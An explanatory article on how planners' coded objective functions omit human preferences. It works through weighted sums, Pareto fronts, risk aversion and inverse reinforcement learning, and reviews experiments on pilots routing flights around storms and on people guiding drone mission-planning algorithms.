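# Coded objectives and unstated human preferences in automated planning under uncertainty

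## What a planner's coded objective includes and leaves out

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence and operations research that computes courses of action. A planner starts from a description of a situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and works out a plan, such as a route for an aircraft, an order of deliveries or a schedule for several drones. Many plans usually reach the same goal, so the planner needs a way to rank them. Its designers write a formula in advance that turns every plan into a number, and the planner searches for the plan with the best number. Different fields call this formula an objective function, a utility, a reward or, when lower is better, a cost. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) describe the usual arrangement for unmanned vehicles as an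 "a priori coded objective function" (shortened here to "coded objective"), in which the designers choose the variables and fix their weights.

The people who receive the plans also judge them, and they may weigh things that the coded objective omits. A drone operator ordered to cover valuable targets quickly may also care about getting the drone back. If that concern isn't in the coded objective, it is an unstated factor, and it may lead the operator to reject or alter the top-scoring plan. The plan may really have been worse for the operator's purposes, in which case the objective should be corrected. Or the plan may have been fine, and the operator made a mistake that did harm. These cases are harder to tell apart than they seem, and the difference matters because the first is a reason to give people more say over planners and the second is a reason to give them less.

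### Factors, weights and constraints

Most coded objectives are weighted sums. The designers choose some measurable factors, f₁, f₂ and so on, give each a weight, and add up:

score of a plan = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The weights determine how much of one factor the planner will trade for another. If a point of target value counts +1 and a minute of flight counts −1, the planner will fly an extra minute whenever that gains more than one point. A factor left out of the sum has, in effect, a weight of zero, so the planner will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in the sum. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose formula rewards progress towards the destination but omits the passengers' experience, so harsh acceleration does not lower its score.

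Engineers often choose the weights by trial and error. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a reservoir that has to generate power, irrigate farms and avoid floods. An engineer sets a large penalty for flooding and a reward for power, runs the planner, and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. One problem is that the weights affect outcomes only indirectly, so doubling the reward for power may not double the power generated. Another is that the engineer ends up deciding how to balance these goals, a decision that belongs to whoever is responsible for the reservoir. When Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their formulas for self-driving cars, all eight teams that replied had tuned them by trial and error. These were research prototypes, and commercial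 planners may have been designed more carefully.

Unlike a weight, a constraint is a limit that every plan must respect. Under a ceiling of 100 km, a 101 km route is rejected however good it is otherwise, while a 99 km route is not penalized for its length. People tend to be more flexible. Clare and colleagues describe a scheduler that Howe and co-workers built for the US Air Force's satellite control network, to handle requests that no schedule could satisfy in full. Users picked the schedule they thought best despite its violations, then changed it to correct mistakes and fit in emergencies. Howe's team doubted that a formula written in advance could capture such judgements, because people's evaluations were probably nonlinear and the algorithm lacked some of the necessary information.

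Some plans can be compared without weighting the factors. If one plan is at least as good as another on every factor and better on at least one, it is the better plan whatever the weights. The plans that no other plan beats in this way form the Pareto front. Switching from one of these to a plan that is better on one factor always means doing worse on another, so choosing among them requires a judgement about how much each factor matters.

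Weighted sums express such judgements imperfectly. Suppose a drone has three possible routes: a fast one that takes 30 minutes with a 15% chance of losing the drone, a middle one that takes 42 minutes with an 8% chance, and a slow one that takes 50 minutes with a 1% chance. All three are on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum of time and risk selects the middle route. It beats the fast route only if a percentage point of risk counts for more than about 1.7 minutes, and the slow route only if it counts for less than about 1.1. Someone who prefers the middle route may be perfectly consistent, but the formula cannot represent that preference. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) explains that weighted sums reach only the plans on the front's convex hull, roughly the places where a taut string would touch the front. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective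 Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) proposes scoring each plan by its worst weighted factor instead. If a percentage point of risk counts as five minutes, the fast, middle and slow routes score 75, 42 and 50, and the middle route wins with the lowest score. However, finding the best path through a network with such a score is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

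### Two kinds of uncertainty

The standard way for a planner to represent actions with uncertain outcomes is a Markov decision process, a model that lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such step. The planner then outputs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2012) explains that most planners of this type pick the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average total reward over all the ways events might unfold, weighted by their probability.

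All of this assumes that the model is right. It may be wrong because a probability is out of date or something happens that nobody thought to list, and an average over the listed outcomes gives no protection against an unlisted one. Clare and colleagues call optimisation algorithms "notoriously 'brittle'" for this reason. A brittle planner tends to fail in situations its designers did not model. Engineers can reduce the problem on a production line by arranging the surroundings to exclude surprises, but they cannot do this outdoors. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat the ability to sense a change and replan as central to what autonomy means. Replanning updates the machine's estimate of the world, but unless someone also revises the coded objective, the new plan will have the same omissions as the old one.

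### Two plans for one drone

A small invented example shows how much an override can conceal. A planner has found two plans for a drone:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Target value (points) | 100 | 92 |
| Flying time (minutes) | 30 | 32 |
| Distance (km) | 120 | 90 |
| Chance of losing the drone | 15% | 4% |

The coded objective is target value minus minutes. Plan A scores 100 − 30 = 70 and plan B scores 92 − 32 = 60. The planner therefore proposes A, but the operator flies B.

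Plan B can be the better choice once the score includes drone losses or distance, which appear in the lower half of the table. On the two coded factors alone, choosing it looks like an error. Plan A has the higher value and the shorter time, so B is not on the Pareto front, and no sensible weights on value and minutes can put it ahead. If a lost drone subtracts L points, the expected scores become 70 − 0.15L for A and 60 − 0.04L for B, and B leads when L is more than about 91. If the score instead omits losses and subtracts k points per kilometre, A scores 70 − 120k and B scores 60 − 90k, so B leads when k is more than a third.

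The operator may care about both the drone and the distance, in which case B wins whenever 0.11L + 30k is greater than 10. An operator who values a drone at 50 points and a kilometre at 0.2 prefers B (5.5 + 6 = 11.5), although neither value would be enough alone. The choice of B therefore rules out some combinations of L and k but leaves infinitely many possible, including some in which risk doesn't matter and some in which distance doesn't. Offering the operator a third plan, C, can rule out more. C matches A in everything except distance, which is 90 km, like B's. An operator who cared only about distance would switch to C, and one who cared only about the drone would stay with B.

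Inverse reinforcement learning turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. A planner starts with an objective and computes behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the reverse problem of recovering an objective from observed behaviour. In a common version, the analyst assumes the objective is a weighted sum of factors such as kilometres, minutes and losses, with unknown weights. The analyst computes how a person with some trial weights would behave, then adjusts the weights until the total for each factor matches the real data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites the method's use on 110 million Google Maps trips, where a model with 360 million parameters improved route quality by 16–24%.

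The ambiguity in the drone example does not go away with scale. Ng and Russell identified it as the key difficulty: a large set of objectives fits the same behaviour. (A formula that gives every plan zero points fits any behaviour.) Rawat and Rust warn that two objectives can agree perfectly on the data and then predict different choices once the environment changes. They also note that, under suitable assumptions, watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant. Plan C is a small version of that experiment. The ambiguity matters less when the goal is imitation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own unknown standard, even if it never recovers that standard. But this does not help someone who wants to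 know why the operator chose B.

### Pricing a loss and disliking a gamble

Subtracting L points for a lost drone counts the loss but does not by itself make the operator risk-averse. Someone who considers only expected value regards a 15% chance of losing 100 points as being as bad as a certain loss of 15. A risk-averse person would accept a certain loss of more than 15 points to avoid the gamble.

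Liu and Koenig illustrate the difference with a choice between two options. One pays $10 million with probability one half and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is $5 million. The other pays $4.5 million for certain, and many people choose it. Utility theory represents their preferences with a function that converts each total into a degree of satisfaction, then averages the satisfaction rather than the dollars. A straight-line function ranks the options the same way expected value does, but a concave one, in which each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, can rank the certain sum higher. With the concave function Liu and Koenig use, the certain sum has the higher expected utility, at −0.260 compared with −0.525 for the gamble.

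The same thing can happen in the drone example. Suppose the operator values the drone at 60 points, below the 91 at which plan B overtakes plan A on expected value. Plan A then yields 70 points if the drone returns and 10 if it does not, for an average of 61, while plan B yields 60 or 0, for an average of 57.6, so A has the higher expected value. Now suppose the operator has the concave utility U(x) = −(½)^(x/20), where x is the number of points. Plan A's expected utility is about −0.181 and plan B's is −0.160, so B is the better choice, even though the drone's value has not changed and there is no penalty for distance. Other departures from expected value include prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities and feel losses more than gains, and measures of tail risk, which depend only on the worst outcomes.

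This makes it harder to infer objectives from choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most work in the field assumes people are neutral towards risk, though they often are not. An analyst who made that assumption here, and who knew that distance was irrelevant, would conclude that the operator valued the drone at more than 91 points, when the true figure is 60. The estimate would fit the observed choice but could cause errors if a planner used it for other decisions, such as how much to spend on a spare.

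Designers set a risk tolerance even if they never think about it. Knox and colleagues calculated the tolerance implied by published formulas for self-driving cars. For each formula, they compared the scores for a completed trip, a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked, and looked for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same. This is the same arithmetic as for the 91-point threshold, except that the penalty is known and the probability is unknown. Of the nine formulas that allowed the calculation, seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked. Even the strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as the team's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Probably no one wanted this. A designer might choose a light crash penalty because a heavy one can teach a clumsy learning program never to move, but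 Knox and colleagues say the penalty can start light in training and rise to its proper level as the driving improves.

### Four reasons for choosing another plan

A person may reject the top-scoring plan because the objective omits a factor or gives one the wrong weight, because the planner's model of the world is wrong, or because the person is mistaken. More than one of these can apply to the same rejection.

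In the simplest case of a missing factor, the operator wants the drone back but the coded objective covers only value and time. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such gaps in simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. One of their programs set the level of social distancing in a simulated epidemic, using a formula that covered health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger versions of the program imposed restrictions early, before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average severity of the rules low, but such a policy might provoke unrest. The researchers wrote the "true" objective themselves, so the experiment shows how an omission affects a plan, not what real officials prefer. A traffic program had a less obvious gap in its formula, which used average speed as a stand-in for commuting time. Its larger versions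 learned to hold cars on the slip road so that everyone else could drive faster.

When a weight is wrong, the formula includes the factor but counts it too much or too little. Suppose the coded objective subtracts 50 points for a lost drone, while the operator would subtract 200. The planner computes 62.5 for A and 58 for B, so it proposes A, but with the operator's weight the scores are 40 and 52, which favors B. A wrong weight can also be harmless. The planner proposes A for any penalty below 91, so coding 50 when the operator would have chosen 80 does no damage in this instance. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that underweighting health in the epidemic simulation did not make the true objective fall as the programs grew larger, whereas omitting political cost did.

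A planner's model can be wrong about the facts even when its objective is correct. If the operator knows of a headwind on A's route that will stretch the flight to 45 minutes, A's real score is 55, and B is the better choice by the planner's own formula. Hayes and colleagues distinguish a wrong model from a wrong weight with the example of a household robot that smashes a vase because swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner might think the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which is a complaint about the model. Or the owner might accept the estimate but think that saving the vase was well worth such a small chance of a harmless bump, which is a complaint about the weights. No one can tell from a single combined score which complaint is apt. The observer's model can also be wrong. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026),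 a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of usable transport.

Human error covers misreadings, arithmetic slips and faulty habits of judgement. An operator who misread A's target value as 80 would score A at 50 and choose B in good faith. A choice is an error if the operator, on seeing the slip, would change it without any change in what they want. This is very difficult to detect from behaviour alone, because an analyst inferring an objective needs some account of how people's choices fall short of it, and the choices are also the evidence for that account. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, which show that an algorithm trying to learn the objective and this account together from a single stream of data always has degenerate solutions available if it favours the simplest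 joint explanation. Telling error from preference therefore requires evidence beyond the choice itself, such as the operator's explanation of it, a second decision under altered conditions, or a result the operator would accept as a failure.

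## Pilots and dispatchers routing flights around storms

In the early 1990s, a group based at Ohio State University ran an experiment that collected this kind of evidence. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer that could plan routes around storms, and varied how much of the planning it did. The pilots, all men, thought aloud as they worked. Smith and McCoy (1991) explain in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the project, that they then asked each pilot to judge all the plausible routes, including any he had not explored. Researchers can therefore compare a pilot's choice with what he said while making it and what he thought of it later.

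### The computer and its three versions

Airliners often leave their planned route because of the weather. The crew, air traffic control and the airline's dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, must then choose a new one. The researchers built a simulation of this task, the Flight Planning Testbed, using the fuel consumption and speeds of a Boeing 757. One screen showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed each leg of a route with its altitude and turbulence, and compared the distance, flying time and remaining fuel of up to four routes.

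For any given route, the program computed the altitudes and speeds that would burn the least fuel in the expected winds. It could also search for the shortest route to the chosen airport that stayed within set limits on turbulence and precipitation. Routes within those limits were scored only on distance, so there was no penalty for passing just outside a storm. Because the program treated the forecast as certain, it also made no distinction between a storm that might grow and one that would not.

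The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions:

- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigational fix after another, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- In the request version, the pilot could also set the limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but it also displayed a suggested route at the outset, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation. The instructions told pilots that they could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own.

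All three groups had the same maps and weather data and worked through the same four flights in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, for the Joliet and New Orleans flights, passed the storm on the same side as that route. The sketching group never saw the computer's route.

| Flight | Computer's route | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
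|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | north, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | north | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | east, between two storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | north | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### A gap between two storms

The researchers picked the San Antonio flight because the automatically suggested route was poor, though the weather came from real data. There were scattered thunderstorms along the way, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The suggested route went east between two severe storms, very close to the forecast position of an intense cell. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, so the two could have merged and closed the gap.

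A better route ran to the west, but the program offered it only to pilots who relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation. The strictest settings produced the riskier plan because the program avoided some rough air in the west by sending the aircraft through a gap that would be smooth only if the forecast was right.

One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, compared with three in the request group and four in the automatic group. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the design made no difference, randomly splitting those 20 pilots into two groups of ten would still produce a gap at least this wide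 about 30% of the time. The pilots in the automatic group had also just seen two sound suggestions, which may have made them more trusting.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one general way around the storms, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. Several of those who ended up going east had considered a western route first. After noting the computer's eastern suggestion, they worked out a western route and found that the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes during the last third of the flight. They rejected the western route for that reason and, with no other alternative in mind, went back to the suggestion. A pilot in the request group also found turbulence on his western route, but he kept the route and raised the altitude of the affected leg.

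Layton and colleagues point out that these pilots eliminated a plan on one criterion without comparing the two plans overall. The pilots also applied the criterion unevenly. The display showed turbulence in the west but not the chance that the eastern gap would close, and the pilots gave no sign of having considered that chance. Because the computer had built the eastern route to satisfy the limits that the display made easy to check, a pilot could examine both routes with some care and still pick the worse one.

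The sketching pilot who went east made a different mistake. He chose one leg at a time, always heading for the fix that seemed further from the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He seems to have turned east because of storm cells south of Pueblo, Colorado, which appeared in the forecast but not on the current radar. He should have used the current weather for such an early part of the flight.

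Most of these choices look like errors rather than an unusual preference for flying between storms. Smith and McCoy report that the four pilots in the automatic group concluded in the debriefing that the route was a very poor choice. The sketching pilot also said that the western route was clearly preferable. This nearly meets the earlier test of an error, though a pilot asked to review his decision may guess that something was wrong with it.

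### How close to fly

The Northbrook flight gives stronger evidence that a suggestion can stop people from considering a factor the computer has left out. A line of storms blocked the original route, and all 30 pilots went around it to the north, but they left different amounts of room. The computer's route turned back towards the destination early, passing close to the storm's forecast position, while a more cautious route stayed north for another leg. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the tight route. Only two of the ten sketching pilots did, and six took a wider route. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p < 0.004).

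The pilots' remarks suggest why. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to zoom in on the map and decide which leg to fly next. Where the two routes split, they could see how close one came to the storm, and some wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go," one said. Pilots who had a complete route from the computer tended to look at it on a map of the whole country, check its time and fuel, and accept it. Whether they had asked for the route apparently made no difference, since nine out of ten in each group accepted it.

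Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the groups probably had similar risk tolerance at the start. Yet anyone who inferred the pilots' objectives from their choices would conclude that the sketching group valued distance from a storm highly and that the other two groups cared mainly about fuel and time. The pilots who accepted the suggested route may have cared about safety margin as much as anyone but not thought about it. An airline that logged accepted suggestions and treated them as a record of what its pilots wanted would still conclude that the coded objective needed no term for margin.

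Some of the extra distance in the routes pilots sketched may not have come from caution. Efficient routes are hard to find by hand, and two of these pilots left the original route too late, which wasted fuel. But the pilots who kept well clear of the storm talked about it moving as they sketched, which difficulty finding efficient routes would not explain.

The researchers had predicted that people who received suggestions would think less about uncertainty, but they had not expected that to matter on this flight. They write that they had made the same mistake as the pilots in the automatic group.

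Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's advice more weight than it deserves, or to overlook what the computer has not flagged. The Northbrook and San Antonio results fit that description, but Layton and colleagues consider labels such as "overreliance" too shallow to guide a designer. Telling pilots to be less trusting would not have helped much on the San Antonio flight, because nearly all of those who received a suggestion were already working out alternatives. Seeing a particular view of the map at a particular moment seems to have mattered on the Northbrook flight, and only the sketching version required it.

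### What the pilots weighed

The computer's score left out other factors besides safety margin. Smith and McCoy quote pilots who raised several of them while comparing routes. One favoured going west of a storm because it left "a lot more options". Another thought passengers' comfort was worth some extra fuel, and a third preferred a southern route because of the usual air traffic. One asked where the forecast had come from and how reliable it was. On the San Antonio flight, a sketching pilot chose a route far to the west even though it burned more fuel, and noted that he could divert to Albuquerque, El Paso or Dallas. The program computed how much fuel would be left on arrival, but its score did not reflect whether a route passed near other airports.

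Crews also raised such concerns before the testbed existed. In an earlier flight-simulator study that Smith and McCoy's report also covers, a crew came upon a gap between two storms, much like the one on the way to San Antonio. "There's not 20 miles between them," one crew member said. "I vote total deviation."

The New Orleans flight shows how much pilots can differ without any of them making an obvious mistake. An isolated thunderstorm near Dallas was drifting slowly north-east. The northern route was three minutes shorter than the southern one and used 368 pounds (about 2%) less fuel, but it passed on the side the storm was moving towards. Pilots' rule of thumb is to pass storms on the upwind side instead. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. One who went north had noticed the storm's direction but thought either route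 would work, so he took the one that used less fuel. One who went south had asked the computer for a route twice and got the northern one both times. He weighed the uncertainty of the forecast against the cost of avoiding the storm, and chose the route that was sure to miss it.

How much safety the second pilot expected to gain from the 368 pounds of fuel depended on how far he thought the storm would move, so the figure alone doesn't show how much he valued safety. Two pilots with the same risk tolerance could choose different routes because they had different ideas about how Texas thunderstorms behave. Layton and colleagues say they cannot use their data to separate differences in what pilots valued from differences in their training or their mental models of weather and traffic. They conclude that designers should always let people create their own plans, since there is no objective way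 to say who was right.

### Where suggestions helped

People also left things out, and on the Joliet flight the computer's route protected them from the consequences. A line of storms again blocked the way, and the southern storm looked smaller than the northern one. The routes around the two were nearly the same length, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten had never opened the wind map. In the other two groups, 19 of the 20 pilots went north.

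Unlike the wider routes on the Northbrook flight, these detours gave the pilots nothing they were known to want. They wasted fuel and time, which the pilots cared about and the testbed reported. The pilots who sketched routes also had trouble finding good ones when the weather was complicated. On the San Antonio flight, two of them made six attempts each before settling on a route. A third avoided the dangerous gap by flying around the eastern edge of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

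Across all four flights, the results do not favour withholding suggestions. On every flight except the one to San Antonio, Layton and colleagues judged all the chosen plans acceptable, whichever version the pilots had used. Whether withholding suggestions is better overall depends on how often situations like the San Antonio one arise and how bad the outcome would be. An experiment with four hand-picked scenarios cannot measure how often they arise in service. It might be reasonable to accept eight extra minutes on many flights to avoid one flight into a thunderstorm, but that is a judgement about risk.

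### Keeping a person in the loop

The usual remedy for a brittle planner is to have the computer propose a plan and a person "in the loop" make the final decision, in the hope that the person will supply whatever the designers left out. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, call this the typical "safety valve" and list the failures it has to catch. Designers may not foresee every situation, or they may knowingly use an oversimplified model to save time or money, or because the technology allows nothing better. They may also misjudge how their program will behave in a situation they did foresee, or make mistakes in building it.

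A person can act as a safeguard only if they evaluate the plan independently enough to notice what is missing. The 1997 paper draws on the 30 pilots and on a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, the report on the dispatchers, describes the two experiments as identical apart from the participants. Smith, McCoy and Layton conclude that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation can affect how the person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. A reviewer who has already seen the computer's plan may therefore be least useful when that plan is poor, which is the case the review is meant to catch.

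Even before they had all their results, Smith and McCoy objected to making people do more of the planning as a general remedy. If a computer were a perfect planner, they wrote, it would be silly to keep a person involved. The case for involving people depends on designers being fallible, but pilots and dispatchers are fallible too, and slower. The sketching pilot who found the dangerous eastern route without any help made such a mistake, as did those who flew into headwinds on the way to Joliet. Designers need to know how a given tool affects people's thinking in a given kind of situation, which usually means testing it on a wide range of scenarios.

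Layton and colleagues suggest several changes, none of which they tested. The computer could display the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could warn the pilot when a route comes too close to a developing storm, or not suggest such routes. Dispatchers and crews could review each other's plans. The researchers add that people might fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one.

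Showing two routes would probably have helped more on the Northbrook flight than on the San Antonio flight. Most of the automatic group had already compared alternatives on the San Antonio flight, and several still returned to the eastern route because they did not consider that the gap might close. A warning would have raised that possibility directly. But designers can only warn about dangers they have thought of, and they could also put those dangers into the coded objective. Neither remedy covers factors nobody has foreseen, which are the main reason for having a person there.

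Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines use Flyways, a program that suggests improvements to a route while they are planning it. Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* reports that they decide case by case whether to use a suggested route. In a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, according to Aerospace America, and the airline went on to license the software.

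That acceptance rate is far below the nine out of ten on the Northbrook flight, but it is hard to interpret. The dispatchers may have turned down two thirds of the suggestions because Flyways left out something that mattered, or because they preferred familiar routes. They may also have accepted some suggestions when they would have drawn a better route themselves. An airline could find out by having some dispatchers plan a flight before seeing the suggestion and comparing their routes with those of colleagues who saw it first.

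## Six people planning drone missions with a guided algorithm

The pilots in the storm experiment could reject the computer's route, but they could not make it include distance from a storm in its score. Forest, Kahn, Thomer and Shapiro (2007), in *The Design and Evaluation of Human-Guided Algorithms for Mission Planning*, tested a planner that allowed this kind of correction. Six people used it to plan missions for several drones, and in some versions they could change how much each factor counted. The plans that did best on the two goals emphasised in the instructions came from a version in which participants could not change the objective. But participants gave their highest rating to the version that gave them the most control over the objective.

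Clare and colleagues present this as people having different objectives from the planner's. Their experiment is one of the few in which people could have told the planner what they wanted, so it is especially relevant to whether departures from a coded objective reflect preference or error. But it is very small, and its main result has several possible explanations.

### Two jobs for a person

In a human-guided algorithm, the computer searches for plans and a person steers the search. Thomer describes the experiment in a 2007 MIT thesis, *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms* (some citations spell the name "Thorner"). Thomer wanted such a tool because military planning problems keep changing and people's objectives are hard to build into a solution. Thomer also wanted users to trust the algorithm as much as it deserved and no more. Thomer therefore tested a way of choosing the algorithm,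 controls and displays together, so that users could see enough of how a plan was made to judge it, and expected this to improve both their trust and their plans.

Forest and Kahn had worked on similar tools in *Experimental evaluation of human-machine collaborative algorithms in planning for multiple UAVs* (Malasky, Forest and colleagues, 2005). Malasky's MIT thesis from the same year, *Human machine collaborative decision making in a complex optimization system*, was about forming teams of drones, choosing their reconnaissance and strike tasks, and putting the tasks in order. Such problems can be too large to solve exactly in a useful time, and the usual shortcuts can produce poor plans. Malasky had people help create the options that the algorithm chose from. One option might be for a certain team to visit certain targets in a certain order. The experiments showed that this could produce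 better plans in less time.

In Malasky's design, the person helps the computer search for plans. Good help should raise the plans' scores on the coded objective, so the score is a fair test of that help. Clare and colleagues cite a study of this type by Scott, Lesh and Klau, in which people's interventions improved vehicle routes, although some people worked with the computer much better than others.

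A person who changes the weights is correcting the objective itself, so a successful correction can produce a plan that scores lower on the old objective. Forest and colleagues gave people controls for correcting the objective but compared the results on two fixed measures, which are better suited to testing whether people improve plans under a fixed objective than whether they correct the objective well.

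### The task and the results

The participants planned each mission before it began, using a set of targets with known values and risks. Each search took 20 to 30 seconds, and planning could take up to 15 minutes in total. The algorithm scored plans on five factors: total target value, risk, distance, mission time and the percentage of available missiles used. According to Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, some versions had sliding bars for changing the weight of each factor. The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value while minimising mission time, but participants could judge plans by any of the five factors.

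Since the researchers supplied the targets' values and risks, the participants had little reason to think they had information the planner lacked. One of the four reasons for choosing another plan, that the planner's facts are wrong, is therefore less likely here than it was for pilots looking at a forecast. The formula also had a place for risk and distance, but the stated criteria left them out, so participants who cared about them had to decide for themselves how much they should count.

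The fixed version's plans scored best on value and time, so Forest and colleagues concluded that participants had probably chosen plans for other reasons too, including risk and distance. In discussions after the experiment, participants confirmed that they had set their own risk tolerance and had considered more than value and time. They also found adjusting the weights intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more. Clare and colleagues report which version scored best but not by how much, so it is unclear how much target value the participants gave up.

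### Why the fixed version was likely to win

If the fixed weights matched the researchers' two measures and the algorithm always found the top-scoring plan, no participant could have beaten the fixed version by moving a slider. That would be true both of a cautious participant who gave more weight to risk and of someone who moved the sliders at random. The ranking would then provide almost no evidence of what people wanted.

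The real conditions may have been less strict. Clare and colleagues do not give the fixed weights, and an algorithm that stops after 30 seconds may not have found the best plan. Many fast search methods can get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but worse than a very different one. New weights might lead the search to a plan that is better even by the old standard. The adjustable versions therefore had some chance of beating the fixed one, but the comparison still favoured the fixed version.

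The instructions also didn't specify how many minutes a point of target value was worth. A participant who considered only value and time could therefore score badly just by trading them at a different rate from the researchers. The invented plans below, scored as target value minus minutes, show how little can be learned from a low score.

| | Target value | Minutes | Risk | Distance (km) | Missiles used | Score |
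|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | 100 | 40 | 12% | 300 | 60% | 60 |
| Participant 1 | 90 | 34 | 12% | 300 | 60% | 56 |
| Participant 2 | 95 | 43 | 5% | 260 | 60% | 52 |
| Participant 3 | 95 | 43 | 12% | 310 | 60% | 52 |

Participant 1 gave up ten points of value to save six minutes, which is reasonable for someone in more of a hurry than the formula assumes. Participant 2's plan is worse than the fixed version's on both stated criteria, but it has less than half the risk and covers a shorter distance. Participant 3's plan has the same score as participant 2's but no compensating benefit. No sensible weighting of the five factors could justify it, so participant 3 either made a mistake or cared about something other than those factors.

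Researchers with the real plans could sort them this way, by checking whether each lower-scoring plan was better on some other factor. A plan like participant 3's is good evidence of a mistake, but one like participant 2's may be low in risk by accident. Such accidents become more likely as the number of factors grows. If the factors were independent, one randomly chosen plan would beat another on at least one of two factors three times in four, and on at least one of five factors 31 times in 32.

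### Preference or clumsy reweighting

If the same six people used all the versions, as Clare's description suggests, their risk tolerance can't by itself explain why their plans differed between versions, because they brought the same tolerance to each one. The adjustable versions must have either let them follow preferences they couldn't act on in the fixed version, or given them more ways to make mistakes.

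Users can set the sliders wrong in many ways. Only the weights' relative sizes matter, so raising the weight on risk makes target value and time count for less, even if the user doesn't move those sliders. Five sliders with five positions each would allow 3,125 settings, and a participant who spent the full 15 minutes running searches could try between 30 and 45 of them.

Some factors also interact in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose two targets are near each other and drones fly at 120 km/h. If two drones take one target each and fly 60 km apiece, the mission takes 30 minutes and the total distance is 120 km. If one drone takes both targets, it flies only 80 km, but the mission takes 40 minutes. Giving distance enough weight makes the planner switch to the single drone. Two participants could choose the same slider settings and both truthfully say they had taken distance into account,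 but the plan would be right for one who wanted less flying and wrong for one who assumed that shorter distances meant a shorter mission.

The discussions are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear. They make it hard to believe that the participants were trying only to maximise value and minimise time and failed, but they do not show how much of the lost score came from pursuing something else the participants wanted. Forest and colleagues' participants also gave their reasons after the experiment, when concern about risk would be a natural and respectable explanation for almost any plan. By contrast, the pilots in the storm experiment talked about the chance of a storm moving while they were still drawing their routes, before they had any result to defend.

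Six people are also too few for counts to show much. Suppose each participant made one plan with fixed weights and one with adjustable weights. If the two versions were equally good, all six participants would do better with the same version about 3% of the time, and at least five would do so about 22% of the time. Anything short of a unanimous result would be unconvincing unless the differences were large and consistent. The same applies to the discussions, because even if only 80% of people considered risk when judging such plans, all six members of a randomly chosen group would do so about 26% of the time. Thomer reports that the trust-based design had a significant effect on trust and on the algorithm's performance, but had a significant effect on the quality of the final plans only in some cases.

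The high rating for the most adjustable version also fits both explanations. People may have trusted their plans more because the plans suited them better, or because they had helped make them. Their trust was well placed if the plans should be judged by the participants' own priorities, but not if they should be judged by the value and time measures. Thomer concluded that users needed more information about the algorithm, its search and the final plan before they could judge how far to trust it.

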